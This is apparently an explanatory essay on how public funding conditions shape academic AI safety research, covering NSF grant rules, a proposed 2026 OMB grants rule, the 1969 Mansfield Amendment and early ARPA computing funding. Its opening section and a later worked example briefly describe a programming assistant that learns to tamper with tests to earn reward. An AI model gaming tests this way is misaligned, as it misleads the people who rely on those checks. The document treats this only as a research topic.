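# How government funding conditions shape academic AI safety research

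## How governments pay for university research, and what a condition is

Governments pay for much of the research that universities do, and they attach conditions to the money. A funding condition is anything a researcher or university must do, be or show to get or keep public research money. Some conditions concern the research itself, such as a requirement to work on a named problem. Others concern staff, secrecy, accounts or the conduct of the university as a whole. The conditions depend heavily on which part of government is paying. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), American computing research in the fifteen years after 1945 depended on money from agencies with a practical mission, above all defence. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which Congress created in 1950 to support science in general, became a significant funder of computing only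 later in the 1950s.

AI safety research, a much newer candidate for this money, is research on preventing harm from AI systems. For example, a team might measure how often disguised requests get a chatbot to give instructions for making a poison. Alignment research is the part of the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. A programming assistant trained with rewards for code that passes a set of tests may learn to tamper with the tests, and an alignment researcher might look for a training method that prevents this. The field also includes interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model as it computes), robustness (whether a system keeps working on unusual or hostile inputs) and evaluation (the measurement of what systems can do and tend to do).

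### Grants, contracts and cooperative agreements

Procurement contracts, grants and cooperative agreements are the three main legal instruments American agencies use to pay universities. Under the United States Code's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021), which dates back to a 1978 act, the choice among them depends mostly on purpose. An agency that mainly wants to acquire property or services for the government's direct use must use a procurement contract. An agency that mainly wants to support or stimulate an activity for a public purpose that Congress has authorised makes a grant if it does not expect "substantial involvement" in the work, and a cooperative agreement if it does.

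So a defence office must use a contract to buy a tool for testing its own chatbots. An agency that pays a laboratory to find out why models tamper with tests uses a grant, or a cooperative agreement if agency staff will help design the experiments. These categories are not strict, because the chapter does not define "substantial involvement" and an agency may use a contract whenever it decides that one is appropriate in a specific case.

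The difference between contracts and grants matters for independence because a government buying research under contract can specify what it is buying. Government contracts also commonly include termination for convenience, which lets the government end the agreement even when the other side is not at fault. Grants traditionally leave the recipient more room, and they are the main form of NSF support. NSF's *Proposal & Award Policies & Procedures Guide (PAPPG)* (2024) gives the agency's estimates for fiscal year 2024. NSF expected to evaluate more than 46,500 proposals and make more than 12,900 awards, of which about 10,800 would be new research grants and the rest cooperative agreements. NSF provides roughly a quarter of federal support for basic research at universities and colleges, so an applicant who dislikes its terms cannot easily ignore it. Because several proposals compete for each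 award, even a mild preference by the funder can influence what applicants write.

### Peer review and programme managers

In peer review, other researchers in the field judge proposals. About 50,000 scientists and engineers a year advise NSF, some on formal committees and some as reviewers of single proposals. Applicants receive the reviews word for word, without the reviewers' names. The reviewers only advise, and NSF staff with expertise in the area recommend which proposals to fund. The National Science Board (2026), which oversees NSF, found that competition with expert review is the best way to award funds. It endorsed NSF's two criteria, intellectual merit and broader impacts, which roughly mean value to science and value to society. It also urged NSF to empower its programme directors in making decisions and building portfolios.

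NSF staff have had more discretion since late 2025. After a 43-day government shutdown and a large cut in its workforce, the agency told staff in *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025) that the minimum number of reviews per proposal would fall from three to two. In rare cases, an NSF employee may write one of the two. Staff may recommend an award without any panel discussion, and panellists can no longer ask to discuss proposals that staff have set aside. The memo describes these changes as a way to clear a backlog and keeps outside review as the norm, but officials can now make recommendations with fewer outside opinions.

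At some agencies, such as DARPA, the US defence agency that funds high-risk research, an official called a programme manager chooses problems and research teams directly. The manager may ask outside scientists for advice but does not need a panel to agree. This can help a young field with few settled methods, since one convinced official can back an idea that most reviewers would mark down. But that official can also lose interest, or move on and leave the work to a successor who never believed in it. Peer review spreads this power among many people, though they may share the habits of their discipline and be unenthusiastic about work that fits none of its categories.

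### Five kinds of condition

A relevance test allows an agency to fund a project only if somebody shows that it serves the agency's mission. The best-known American case is the Mansfield Amendment of 1969, which tied defence research money to military functions. A list of approved problems is a set of topics that the funder decides in advance it will pay for. NSF's *AI Forge*, for example, lists interpretability, adversarial robustness and AI control (methods for keeping a system from doing damage even if its aims are bad). Funders often combine the two conditions. DARPA (2026), which co-sponsors *AI Forge*, describes the work on that list as "unique to national security needs".

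Clauses in the award apply once funding begins. They may govern who can join the project, what the team must report, and whether anyone outside the project must see a paper before publication. The funder may also have the power to end an award early for misconduct, for poor performance or, under broader wording, because its priorities have changed.

Demands on the whole university concern matters such as admissions, hiring or campus rules, and the penalty for refusing can fall on laboratories that had nothing to do with the dispute. This is possible because the university, not the alignment researcher, normally holds the grant. NSF, for example, considers proposals that organisations submit on behalf of researchers, and normally makes the award to the organisation.

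### One project from call to publication

A computer scientist at an American university might apply to NSF for three years of funding to study why models tamper with tests. The models might misunderstand the task, or training might have taught them to pursue the reward by any route.

The first conditions appear in the agency's call for proposals, which sets out what the agency will consider. If the call covers robustness but does not mention alignment, the scientist has to decide whether tampering counts as a failure of robustness. Scientists also face softer pressure over what to put in the proposal. The National Science Board (2025) recommended encouraging investigators to address the full range of societal benefits in their proposals, including "agency and national strategic goals". Although this is only encouragement, applicants in a crowded competition have good reason to treat it as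 a relevance test.

Reviewers then read the proposal, and a programme officer recommends it. In May 2026 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and 41 other agencies proposed new rules for federal grants that could add a further check at this point. According to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026), senior appointees would have to confirm that applications fit agency priorities and the national interest. Discretionary awards would have to "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities" where applicable and lawful. The rule is not in force, and Congress has barred OMB from finalising it, or anything substantially similar, through 11 December 2026. AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026), an appeal by a biologists' association that opposes the rule, warns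 that other agencies are meanwhile writing pieces of it into their own policies.

A university that accepts an award also accepts its terms, most of which were not written for that particular project. According to the Congressional Research Service, the statute that created the programme has the highest authority, followed by federal regulations, then agency guidance and the terms of the individual agreement. When an NSF award notice cites a section of the agency's guide, that section becomes part of the award.

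Eight months in, the scientist notices that tampering seems to depend on an early stage of training that the proposal never mentioned. Under NSF's *Award Administration* (2024), a significant change of method requires only a notice to the agency, which says that investigators "should feel free to pursue interesting and important leads". A change in the project's objectives or scope requires approval in advance. Studying the early stage of training to explain tampering is probably a new method, while dropping tampering to study early training for its own sake is a new objective. Plenty of research falls between the two, and a cautious university may ask permission where a bolder one would send a notice. The scientist also needs to go back to NSF before handing the project to a colleague or cutting the time spent on it by a quarter or more.

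The type of grant determines whether funding is renewed each year. Under a continuing grant, NSF commits money for an initial period, usually a year, and says it intends to continue if funds are available and "the results achieved warrant further support". An earlier manual, NSF's *Standard and Continuing Grants*, made each instalment depend on the agency's review of the annual report but required no new proposal. Under a standard grant, NSF agrees to a level of support for the whole period and promises nothing afterwards. In its December 2025 memo, NSF told staff to prefer standard grants, under a policy meant to reduce commitments in future years. Scientists with standard grants don't face an annual funding decision, but they have to win a new competition to continue their funding after the third year.

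The agency can also stop the project midway. Existing federal rules let an agency end an award that no longer serves programme goals or agency priorities, but only if the award's own terms provide for this, as FASEB's *Comments of the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology* (2026) points out. The OMB proposal would let an agency end an award whenever it finds that doing so is in its interest. A law firm's analysis, *OMB Calls for More Agency Discretion*, describes the new wording as deliberately modelled on termination for convenience, which is a buyer's right. The proposal would extend that right to awards that, by legal definition, are not purchases.

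NSF had drafted matching changes to its own guide, but withdrew them after receiving more than 3,200 comments (Knott, 2026, *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules*) and will wait for OMB's final text. But FASEB notes that the revised guide still refers to the general federal regulation on termination without specifying a version. The existing termination power therefore still applies to NSF awards, and a broader one would apply as soon as OMB adopted it.

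An ordinary NSF grant interferes least with publication. Recipients are "wholly responsible" for preparing their results for publication, and NSF takes no responsibility for the findings or their interpretation. The agency does not normally support research that requires security classification. But terms that don't govern a paper's content can still affect whether it is published. The draft guide of 2026 would have stopped researchers from charging publication costs to their grants, but NSF dropped that provision too.

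### Four ways to respond

A scientist who wants to study tampering could respond in four ways to the call that lists robustness and leaves out alignment. The scientist might study how models handle hostile inputs instead. This is redirection, in which a researcher changes questions because of a funding condition. The scientist might also run the experiments already planned but describe tampering as a robustness failure, which is relabelling. If a charity or a company pays for the project under its original description, the work has been displaced to another funder. Finally, the scientist might leave the field for another branch of computer science or a job outside research.

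These responses have very different effects on what the world learns about AI systems, but they can look the same in an agency's list of awards. Redirection and relabelling both appear as another grant for robustness, and displacement and departure both appear as a missing grant. Counting keywords in grant titles cannot separate them. Telling them apart requires comparing the experiments a team ran before and after the condition was introduced, or following individual researchers from funder to funder.

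One response can also lead to another. A scientist who relabels a proposal writes the funder's description into the stated objectives, and NSF's rules then require approval to change those objectives. If the work later diverges from the label, the scientist may find it simpler to follow the label. After displacement, the new funder will have conditions too.

### Four freedoms

A publicly funded researcher's independence consists of four separate freedoms: to choose the question, to choose the method, to publish the result, and to keep funding after an unwelcome result. An award can allow one of these freely while restricting another. The imaginary NSF grant gives the scientist wide freedom over method and publication. The scientist also has considerable freedom over the question while writing the proposal, within the limits of the call, but less once the award has fixed the objectives. A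 programme manager might set the question completely but let the team choose the method. A contract might leave both question and method to the researcher but give the sponsor a say over the paper.

Keeping funding after an unwelcome result is the hardest of the four to observe. If the scientist finds that a safety technique the agency has promoted for years makes tampering worse, nobody needs to suppress the paper, because the next proposal can fail, as most proposals do. Neither the scientist nor an outside observer may be able to tell whether the finding contributed to the rejection. A researcher who fears that outcome may decide not to run the experiment, which leaves no rejected proposal to examine.

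## The Mansfield Amendment: requiring research to serve a military function

The Mansfield Amendment, named after Senate Democratic majority leader Mike Mansfield of Montana, was a one-sentence relevance test that Congress imposed on American military research in November 1969. It is Section 203 of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-121* (1969), which authorised the Pentagon's spending on weapons and research for fiscal year 1970. Section 203 barred the Pentagon from using that money to pay for any research project or study without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Some later accounts print "direct or apparent", which would have been easier to satisfy. The "and" meant that the link to the military had to be both close and visible, and the research had to relate to a particular function rather than to defence in general.

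The act did not define any of these terms or specify who should apply them. It authorised about $7.2 billion for military research, development and testing, most of which went to work with an obvious military purpose. The test mainly threatened the $379 million available for basic research, whose military purpose was often hard to see.

### Mansfield's case and the Pentagon's reply

Mansfield thought that university scientists depended too heavily on the military. *Congress Requires Relevance for DOD Research*, a February 1970 news article in Physics Today, reports the NSF figures he used. Under the fiscal 1970 budget request, the Department of Defense would spend $311 million on basic research of the kind that universities traditionally do, and NSF would spend $277 million. Mansfield suggested reducing the defence figure to at most 25 per cent of NSF's by the end of fiscal 1971.

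If NSF's budget had stayed the same, that goal would have left about $69 million of the $311 million. Keeping the combined total at $588 million would have required NSF's budget to grow by about 70 per cent, to $470 million. Mansfield left the choice between these outcomes to the president and Congress, and said that a lower overall level of research "would not be a national calamity". He was asking for civilian agencies to take over the work, but he was willing to see some of it stop.

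The Pentagon at first expected to change very little. In November the office of John Foster, its director of research and engineering, wrote to another senator that the department had long supported only relevant research and Foster expected no new type of review. This angered Mansfield, who replied that Congress did not enact "futile gestures". David Packard, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, then promised that the department would end projects that failed the test.

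Foster answered Mansfield at greater length on 4 December. He disputed the comparison with NSF because the $311 million included a good deal of applied research, much of it classified. He also argued that the military could not leave basic research to NSF, because defence officials needed regular contact with scientists to pick up results early and adjust their programmes. He said NSF would be an "ineffective middleman" unless its staff attended military briefings and laboratory visits. He also said that moving the work from universities to industry or military laboratories would lower quality and raise costs.

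Foster had a reasonable point about contact with scientists, but his letter also showed why the wording of Section 203 was awkward for the department. He defended basic research in fields with "potential contributions" to defence, but Section 203 required a direct relationship, which much of the department's mathematics and physics research did not have.

### How the test worked

Packard had issued a directive on 2 December requiring the manager of each new project to supply a written statement before the department approved it. The statement had to describe the project, its purpose and its direct and apparent relationship to at least one military function. Existing projects needed the same statement before anyone could extend or modify them. If a project had no such relationship, the department had to end it in an orderly way as soon as possible.

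On 29 December Foster's office told the Army, Navy, Air Force and defence agencies to review all their basic research and explain the military purpose of each project in layman's terms. The office acknowledged that clear criteria did not yet exist, and never supplied any. Donald MacArthur, one of Foster's deputies, told Physics Today that it was very difficult to connect a project to a specific military function in one step, "but I could show it in three steps". He said that each project officer would write a paragraph showing why the work conformed, and that the outcome would depend on individual judgement.

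Whether a project qualified could depend on how many steps a reviewer allowed between the research and its military use. Suppose the Navy is funding a mathematician to study how densely spheres can fill a space of many dimensions. Dense packings can be turned into codes, because the centre of each sphere can represent a signal and the space around it leaves room for error. A radio receiver can use such a code to recover a message from noise, and the Navy needs reliable radio to command its ships. A reviewer who allows three steps would approve the project as research on naval communications, while one who allows only a single step would reject the same work as geometry.

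The Navy's procedure openly allowed for this kind of rewriting. Its research office gave staff a list of nine functions, including communications, navigation, surveillance and weaponry, to work into project titles and justifications. Reviewers then sorted projects into those that met the test, those that would meet it if they revised the title or objectives, and those that would fail even with revision. The sphere-packing project might well have passed only after being revised.

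The new descriptions were awkward for some university scientists, who had told students opposed to the Vietnam War that their research was pure. Government files might now describe that research as a contribution to weaponry. Other scientists welcomed the prospect of less military influence on their universities.

MacArthur's account of basic research shows how much the label could change with the audience. When Physics Today asked how much basic physics the department funded, he said it funded none if "basic" meant knowledge for its own sake, which was how he understood NSF's definition. Under a looser definition, knowledge that somebody else would use to solve a problem, he said the department had spent $8.4 million on nuclear physics and $30.8 million on other basic physics in fiscal 1969.

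The department also asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider reviewing every project that seemed marginal. The Academy did not want to judge projects by their relevance to a mission rather than their scientific merit, especially before the department had made its own decisions. Its members could tell whether a proof was original and important, but that expertise was little help in deciding whether the proof's connection to a ship's radio was too indirect. Military officials therefore continued to make the decisions.

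### The projects that failed

In April 1970 Mansfield asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, to check how the Pentagon had carried out the review. GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* (1970) gives the results for about 6,600 basic research projects.

| Service or agency | Projects reviewed | Projects rejected | Share rejected | Fiscal 1970 money in rejected projects |
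|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 1,579 | 64 | 4.1% | $0.4 million |
| Navy | 2,493 | 219 | 8.8% | $4.6 million |
| Air Force | 1,896 | 151 | 8.0% | $3.9 million |
| ARPA | 403 | 0 | 0% | none |
| Defense Atomic Support Agency | 258 | 0 | 0% | none |

The services rejected 434 projects, or 6.5 per cent. Only 220 of these had fiscal 1970 funding, which totalled $8.8 million, or about 2 per cent of the basic research budget. The services had already committed most of that money or were spending it in their own laboratories, so they cancelled only $2.2 million in planned spending. GAO pointed out that a single year's figure understates the loss, because the military usually paid for projects in instalments over many years. The 72 rejected Air Force projects with fiscal 1970 funding had received nearly $19 million in earlier years, and many would probably have continued.

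The rates in the table reflect differences between reviewers as well as in the research. The Army's office in Durham, North Carolina, which handled its university research in mathematics and the physical sciences, judged 78 of its 487 projects insufficiently relevant. Headquarters thought Durham had been too strict and reinstated 14 of the 28 that involved current money. In the Navy, senior officials were usually stricter. Scientific officers close to the work conducted the first two levels of review and rejected five of 200 general physics projects, but the final number rejected was 47. The Chief of Naval Research suggested that senior reviewers were less enthusiastic about the projects than the people directly involved in them.

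At first, Air Force panels classed a project as irrelevant if even one member voted that way. Successive reviews raised the number of projects judged irrelevant from 82 to 95 and then to 202, before a senior official reversed about 42 per cent of the decisions. The official reinstated 73 of 88 astronomy projects after considering their possible uses in communications and surveillance. The reviewers who had rejected them came from other sciences and, in the official's view, did not know enough astronomy to see those uses. Whether a project was judged relevant therefore depended partly on whether any reviewer knew the field well enough to connect the research to a military use.

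One of the two reasons reviewers usually gave for rejecting a project was that the research was too far from any application. The Navy dropped experiments on how animals learn skilled movements partly because the subjects were rats and primates rather than people. After spending about $4.6 million over 15 years on a project to locate and identify radio stars, it dropped that too, although the work had possible uses in navigation.

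The other reason was that the problem was not uniquely military and a civilian agency was responsible for it. Section 203 does not include this criterion, but it fits Mansfield's aim of moving research to civilian funders. The Air Force rejected a project on a better rabies vaccine because it thought the National Institutes of Health, which already supported the same investigator's rabies research, should pay for such work. A panel rejected an Air Force study of violent social protest in the nineteenth century because it seemed a better fit for the State Department, where the panel wanted the work to continue.

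Pure mathematics was especially vulnerable to rejection, accounting for 17 of the Army's 64 rejected projects. One of these concerned Riemann surfaces, geometrical objects that let mathematicians treat a function with several values as if it had only one. The Army had spent about $289,000 on this research over 16 years. Five Army laboratories had accepted the project while commenting that it had no direct application to their needs. Another project, in algebraic topology, had passed eight evaluations even though none of the Army laboratories consulted found it significant to the Army's work. The Army had funded these projects because the National Academy rated the mathematics or the mathematician highly.

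ARPA's computing and AI programmes had to produce the same paperwork, but the agency rejected no projects. Its director told Congress that a review in 1967 and 1968 had already turned its research towards defence, and that the main effect of Section 203 was to put each project's relevance in writing. GAO was not convinced, and questioned a project at two universities to build computer tools for the behavioural sciences, worth nearly $9.6 million. The university had described these as general tools for storing data, running statistics and testing theories. ARPA's four-page statement of relevance added military examples, such as retrieving maps of harbours, keeping track of spare parts and working out why a few fighter pilots in Korea had shot down so many aircraft.

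These uses were possible, but equally so for almost any good statistical software. Military officials told GAO that nearly any research could count as relevant "by use of the proper phrases", and that the hard part was deciding how much relevance the law required. GAO found no common standard and recommended that the White House's budget and science offices help write one.

### A budget cut and a softer law

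The test arrived at the same time as a larger budget cut. The department already had to cut its basic and applied research by 13 to 15 per cent in fiscal 1970, and MacArthur expected the loss from Section 203 to be smaller. The two cuts were hard to tell apart because officials used the test to decide where the budget cut would fall. Grant Hansen, the Air Force's assistant secretary for research and development, explained in Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* (July 1970) that the projects that might fail the test were worth far less than the Air Force had to save, so it used Section 203 mainly to choose which programmes to reduce.

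Much of the money would have disappeared without Section 203, but perhaps from different projects. The amendment also affected research that had not formally failed its test. A scientist whose work was several steps from a weapon was now more likely to lose a contract than a colleague whose work was closer.

Officials also applied the test to money the law did not cover. Section 203 restricted only the funds authorised for fiscal 1970, but Hansen said the Air Force would look critically at projects that ran on earlier money and clearly could not pass the test. It wanted to follow the intent of Congress and not just the letter of the law. The other services did something similar. Of the 434 projects they rejected, 214 involved no fiscal 1970 money.

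By then the test had opponents in Congress. In April 1970 the House Armed Services Committee called the provision "fraught with danger" because it harmed research that the country might need in five or ten years. The House voted in May to drop it, but Mansfield and others hoped to restore it. The result was Section 204 of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-441* (1970), enacted in October. A project now needed only to have, in the Secretary of Defense's opinion, "a potential relationship to a military function or operation".

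The new wording removed almost all of the old restrictions. It required only a potential relationship to a military function. The relationship no longer had to be direct or apparent, and the function no longer had to be specific. MacArthur's three steps would easily satisfy this test, as would the invented sphere-packing project. The new section did cover more money, because it applied to defence research funds authorised by any act, not just the current one. Congress later made the looser test permanent law, and Justia's *2016 US Code* (2016) keeps the same formula.

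The strict test was law for one year, but parts of it survived in Air Force procedure after the 1970 act softened the law. According to a later GAO report, the Air Force then required each research effort to have a "direct and coherent relationship" to one of its functions. Staff also had to consider whether another agency was a more suitable funder and keep a written record of their answer.

### What NSF took over

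Mansfield's plan depended on civilian agencies funding research that the military dropped. MacArthur said that the department would ask NSF or another agency to take over good work that failed the test, and would cancel poor work. The 1970 act also expressed a nonbinding "sense of Congress" that the government should spend more on basic research and channel a larger share of it through NSF. NSF's budget request for fiscal 1971 included an increase partly for this purpose.

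NSF received more money, but not nearly as much as Mansfield's calculations called for. According to the National Science Foundation's *Research Support Activities* (1971), a chapter of its annual report, grants for individual research projects rose from $161.7 million in fiscal 1970 to $174.6 million in fiscal 1971. NSF's share of university research in mathematics and the physical sciences rose substantially, but the extra money did not offset the cuts by other agencies. NSF's director wrote in *First Step in a Decade of Change* (1971) that every discipline had received more, though some of the increase "merely compensated" for support that other agencies had been forced to drop.

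In mathematics, NSF had little room to take on researchers who had lost military support. It had become the largest funder of basic mathematical research at universities, providing slightly more than half of the total, because other funders withdrew. Its own spending had barely changed in five years. Between fiscal 1970 and 1971, the number of its mathematics grants rose from 489 to 535, but their total value rose only from $12.7 million to $12.9 million, so the average grant shrank by about 7 per cent. Some of the additional grants may have gone to mathematicians who had lost military support, but NSF reported its grants by discipline and did not track whether projects had moved from other agencies. Even if all the additional grants went to these mathematicians, they were largely funded with money that NSF was already spending on mathematics.

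### Defence research at Stanford

*Department of Defense R & D in the University* (Glantz and Albers, 1974), published in *Science*, is the most detailed study of how the amendment affected research at a single university. It reported on every defence contract held by Stanford faculty on 9 February 1971. Of these 111 contracts, worth $14.1 million in total, 96 paid for research and 15 for development. The study grew out of a programme of student-initiated courses at the university, during a bitter argument about whether professors with military money were doing military work.

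Glantz, Albers and their colleagues compared the university's description of each project with the short description in the Pentagon's files. They invited the investigators to comment and interviewed the officials who managed the contracts. They also used project codes and the armed services' published research plans to connect all but six of the research contracts to military objectives.

The two sets of descriptions often differed greatly. One Stanford physicist was studying amorphous semiconductors, whose atoms lack the regular arrangement of a crystal. In its file, the Army linked the work to the light-sensitive surfaces in night-vision devices. The physicist objected that "absolutely no connection can be made", and later added that the materials in such devices were too different for his results to be of much use. The Army official in charge of the contract stood by the description.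 The chief scientist of the Army's research office could see why the physicist disagreed, but thought it wrong to say that no connection existed.

The Pentagon explained these differences in a position paper. Its agencies did not ask professors to state the military relevance of their proposals, and officials wrote that part themselves. The Pentagon conceded some truth in the charge that the Mansfield Amendment had provoked the discrepancies. At Stanford, then, the funder often did the relabelling, and the researcher could go on describing the project as pure science.

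Glantz and Albers nevertheless rejected the idea that the military purposes were invented afterwards. They concluded that the amendment had not significantly affected the nature of defence-sponsored work at Stanford, because most of the contracts predated it and already met its test. The military received between four and ten proposals for each one it funded. A proposal needed approval from both outside referees, who judged its scientific merit, and scientists at military laboratories, who judged its usefulness. Officials could choose the proposals that suited them, so they did not need to tell professors what to study.

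Research sometimes had military uses that the scientists doing it would not have expected. The Navy supported a particle accelerator at Stanford, although most of the physics done with its beam had no apparent military application. The Navy was interested in the very large refrigerator that kept the machine close to absolute zero, because similar cooling could make radar and electronic warfare equipment more compact and efficient.

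The study is strong evidence that new descriptions did not mean new experiments, but it could not show all of the amendment's effects. It surveyed contracts active in February 1971, so it left out projects that had already ended in the review. Stanford also had a large engineering school with close ties to the military, so its contracts may have been easier to justify than those of a mathematics department elsewhere. The account of how the military chose proposals comes mainly from officials who spoke in 1971, when they had good reason to say that relevance had always mattered. GAO's files on Army mathematics contradict them. One project was renewed eight times without any sign that anyone had considered its relevance.

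The selection Glantz and Albers describe could also change science without changing any individual project. Defence officials told the Stanford group that laser physics at the university would have had less support without the military, and that theoretical statistics could not have developed in the same areas. At a conference for researchers with Army contracts, the director of the Army's night-vision laboratory hoped that talks by laboratory staff would give professors a chance to "tailor research" to the laboratory's needs. A professor who did so would have redirected their work without any sign of it in the contract.

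### How much of the research changed

In the first year, relabelling was by far the most common effect. The review required a statement of military purpose for each of about 6,600 projects, and more than nine in ten passed. Some statements recorded a purpose the project already had, as Glantz and Albers argue was the case at Stanford, while others, such as ARPA's for its behavioural science software, gave a strained one. There is no evidence in either case that the scientists changed their experiments to match.

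Ordinary budget cuts explain more of the lost money than the amendment's test does. Projects that failed the test accounted for about 2 per cent of the basic research budget, while the department was cutting its basic and applied research by 13 to 15 per cent. The amendment had more effect on which fields lost support. The Air Force rejected 26 of its 27 nuclear physics projects and decided to phase out the programme, and the Navy dropped its programmes in fundamental physics and elementary particles. Some of that work moved to civilian agencies, but NSF's budget could not have absorbed all of it.

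Redirection of research is the hardest effect to find, and the clearest case involves a programme rather than an individual scientist. The Chief of Naval Research thought the Navy's nuclear physics should aim at controlling fusion on Earth instead of studying energy sources in the universe, and rejected projects on that basis. Nobody followed the scientists who lost those contracts to see whether they took up fusion, found another funder or left the field.

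The losses were much larger over a longer period. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) found that defence funding of university research fell by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered. The numbers of university scientists and new PhDs also fell, as did research output. Early-career scientists with defence funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went to industry. Gross and colleagues attribute the withdrawal of funding to political pressure, of which the amendment was one part. The amendment's test rejected projects worth 2 per cent of one year's basic research money, and Congress relaxed it within a year, so it cannot account for most of the decline by itself.

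The amendment may have contributed indirectly to a large-scale redirection of research by changing how officials chose projects. *Fundamental Research in Universities* (1976), by a Defense Science Board panel, said that the Pentagon had, in simplified terms, responded to Mansfield by defining all its research as relevant. Officials filled in forms that tied projects to particular weapon systems or exaggerated their value so badly that many scientists preferred to write their own justifications. The panel thought this continued "overkill" by managers had pushed defence research towards short-term applied work.

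That judgement deserves some caution, because the panel was arguing for a new programme of up to $100 million a year, its evidence from universities was anecdotal, and the research offices of all three services had told it that relations with universities were fine. The panel also attributed the original breakdown to academic opposition to the Vietnam War, and said the amendment had made matters worse. But the mechanism is plausible, since an official who must defend every project separately has good reason to prefer projects whose military use can be explained in one step. The panel recommended that managers instead justify whole fields to Congress and then choose among proposals on quality. The Navy, for example, would have had to explain once why it needed mathematics, rather than justify each mathematics project by its military use.

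## Defence money and the growth of academic computing

In the 1960s, ARPA funded university computing in roughly the way the Defense Science Board panel would recommend in 1976. ARPA's managers justified the field as a whole to the Pentagon and let researchers choose most of the problems. The Pentagon had set up ARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and the agency opened a computing office, the Information Processing Techniques Office, in 1962. Within two years, ARPA was spending more on computer science research than all other federal agencies combined, according to the National Research Council's *Federal Support for Research Infrastructure* (1999).

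### Broad mandates and little paperwork

The office's first head was J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist who wanted computers to become partners in human thinking. President Kennedy had called for better command-and-control systems, which commanders use to gather information and direct their forces. Licklider argued that AI was a key to such systems, but defined AI broadly enough to include proving theorems, understanding language and recognising patterns.

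An ARPA programme manager with a good idea had to convince only two people, the head of the office and the agency's director, according to the National Research Council's *The Organization of Federal Support* (1999). Managers were usually academics on two-year tours who knew the field personally. They often gave contracts lasting several years, so graduate students could count on support until they finished their PhDs. They preferred large teams to individuals and, unlike NSF, did not have to spread the money around the country.

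Project MAC at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) received about $25 million between 1963 and 1970. Its main subject was time-sharing, in which one computer switches between many users so quickly that each seems to have the whole machine. ARPA justified the project to the military as research on command and control, while Licklider hoped for "a profound advance" in how people thought about computing.

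Time-sharing made economic sense because a mainframe's power rose roughly with the square of its price. Ten departments that pooled their money could buy a machine 100 times as powerful as the one each could afford alone, which gave each department ten times as much computing. By the mid-1970s almost every new mainframe used time-sharing. About a third of Project MAC's $2.3 million annual budget went to AI, with few specific objectives.

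Stanford and Carnegie Tech (later Carnegie Mellon) became the other main AI centres. John McCarthy, who had started MIT's AI group with Marvin Minsky, moved to Stanford in 1963 and founded a laboratory. Two years later ARPA gave Stanford enough money to improve its computers and start five large team projects. At Carnegie, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had worked on a modest scale with Air Force and Navy money. Newell later recalled that ARPA's effort "had not been in our wildest imaginings". For the first 10 to 15 years, researchers at these centres could regard their work as essentially free of immediate applications, according to the National Research Council's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999).

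Researchers at ARPA's chosen centres had wide freedom over both question and method, but it depended on the trust of a few officials. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a 2023 column by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, describes how close officials and researchers were. Licklider had taught at MIT before he joined ARPA. He gave MIT a great deal of money, returned to its faculty to run Project MAC, and then went back to ARPA for a second term. Researchers elsewhere had much less access. ARPA trained many young computer scientists at its chosen centres, but did little to help them continue the same work at other universities.

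### Shorter projects and stated uses

Lawrence Roberts took over the computing office in 1969 and set up a formal AI programme with its own subprogrammes. AI now had a separate budget line, which the office had to defend to the Pentagon, the White House and Congress. Researchers had to supply more interim reports and more tangible results. The Mansfield Amendment, passed the same year, also required their work to have a stated military function.

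The budget categories changed too. The office originally classed all its computing research as basic, but by the early 1970s more than half of its budget was for "exploratory development", the Pentagon's next category after basic research. That category accounted for most of the office's growth after 1971. Some of this change reflected the field's progress, since the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, was a large construction project that tested networking ideas from the previous decade. Some of it was probably relabelling. Some programme managers thought the amendment would only require them to rewrite project descriptions, and the National Research Council accepts that they were often right.

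Licklider returned to run DARPA's computing office in 1974 and found that it had changed. Pressure for useful results increased under George Heilmeier, who came from industry and directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977. Robert Kahn, who later headed the computing office, recalled that Heilmeier wanted him to apply a "forcing function" to AI "to produce something that would be useful".

### The speech understanding programme

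Roberts started the Speech Understanding Research programme in 1971 to build a computer system that could understand continuous speech. Earlier systems recognised separate words, such as spoken digits. He went ahead against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee, whose chairman, J.R. Pierce of Bell Laboratories, thought the goal impossible.

Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 English words spoken by anyone. His advisers, who included Newell and Licklider, recommended a target of 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and planned to follow this with a second five-year project. The main groups were at Carnegie Mellon, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) and two companies (Bolt, Beranek and Newman, and the System Development Corporation).

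These targets were much more specific than anything in Project MAC, but the programme began without a complete plan for testing the systems. How hard it is to recognise a vocabulary of 1,000 words depends on what the speaker is allowed to say. If the permitted sentences leave only ten possible words at each point, the computer never has to choose among all 1,000. Two systems could therefore both meet the vocabulary target even if one had a much easier task.

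At the end of the five years, Carnegie Mellon's HARPY system came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them. SRI and the System Development Corporation never got to test their joint system. Researchers argued about how the tests had been run, and some researchers and DARPA managers concluded that the programme had failed. DARPA ended it without funding the second phase. Licklider thought the project had met its main objectives, "but that wasn't enough to save it", because it had not produced a conspicuously good device. The measurable targets did little to protect the researchers because they and DARPA had not agreed in advance on what would count as meeting them.

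One of the programme's most important results came from an approach then outside the mainstream of AI. James and Janet Baker, graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, built a system called DRAGON that relied on statistics instead of rules of grammar or knowledge of the subject. It used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the audible output of a sequence of hidden states, such as the sounds that make up words. The computer calculates which sequence most probably produced the recording, taking into account how often words follow one another. If a recording matches "navy ships" and "navy chips" equally well, the computer selects "ships" because that word follows "navy" more often.

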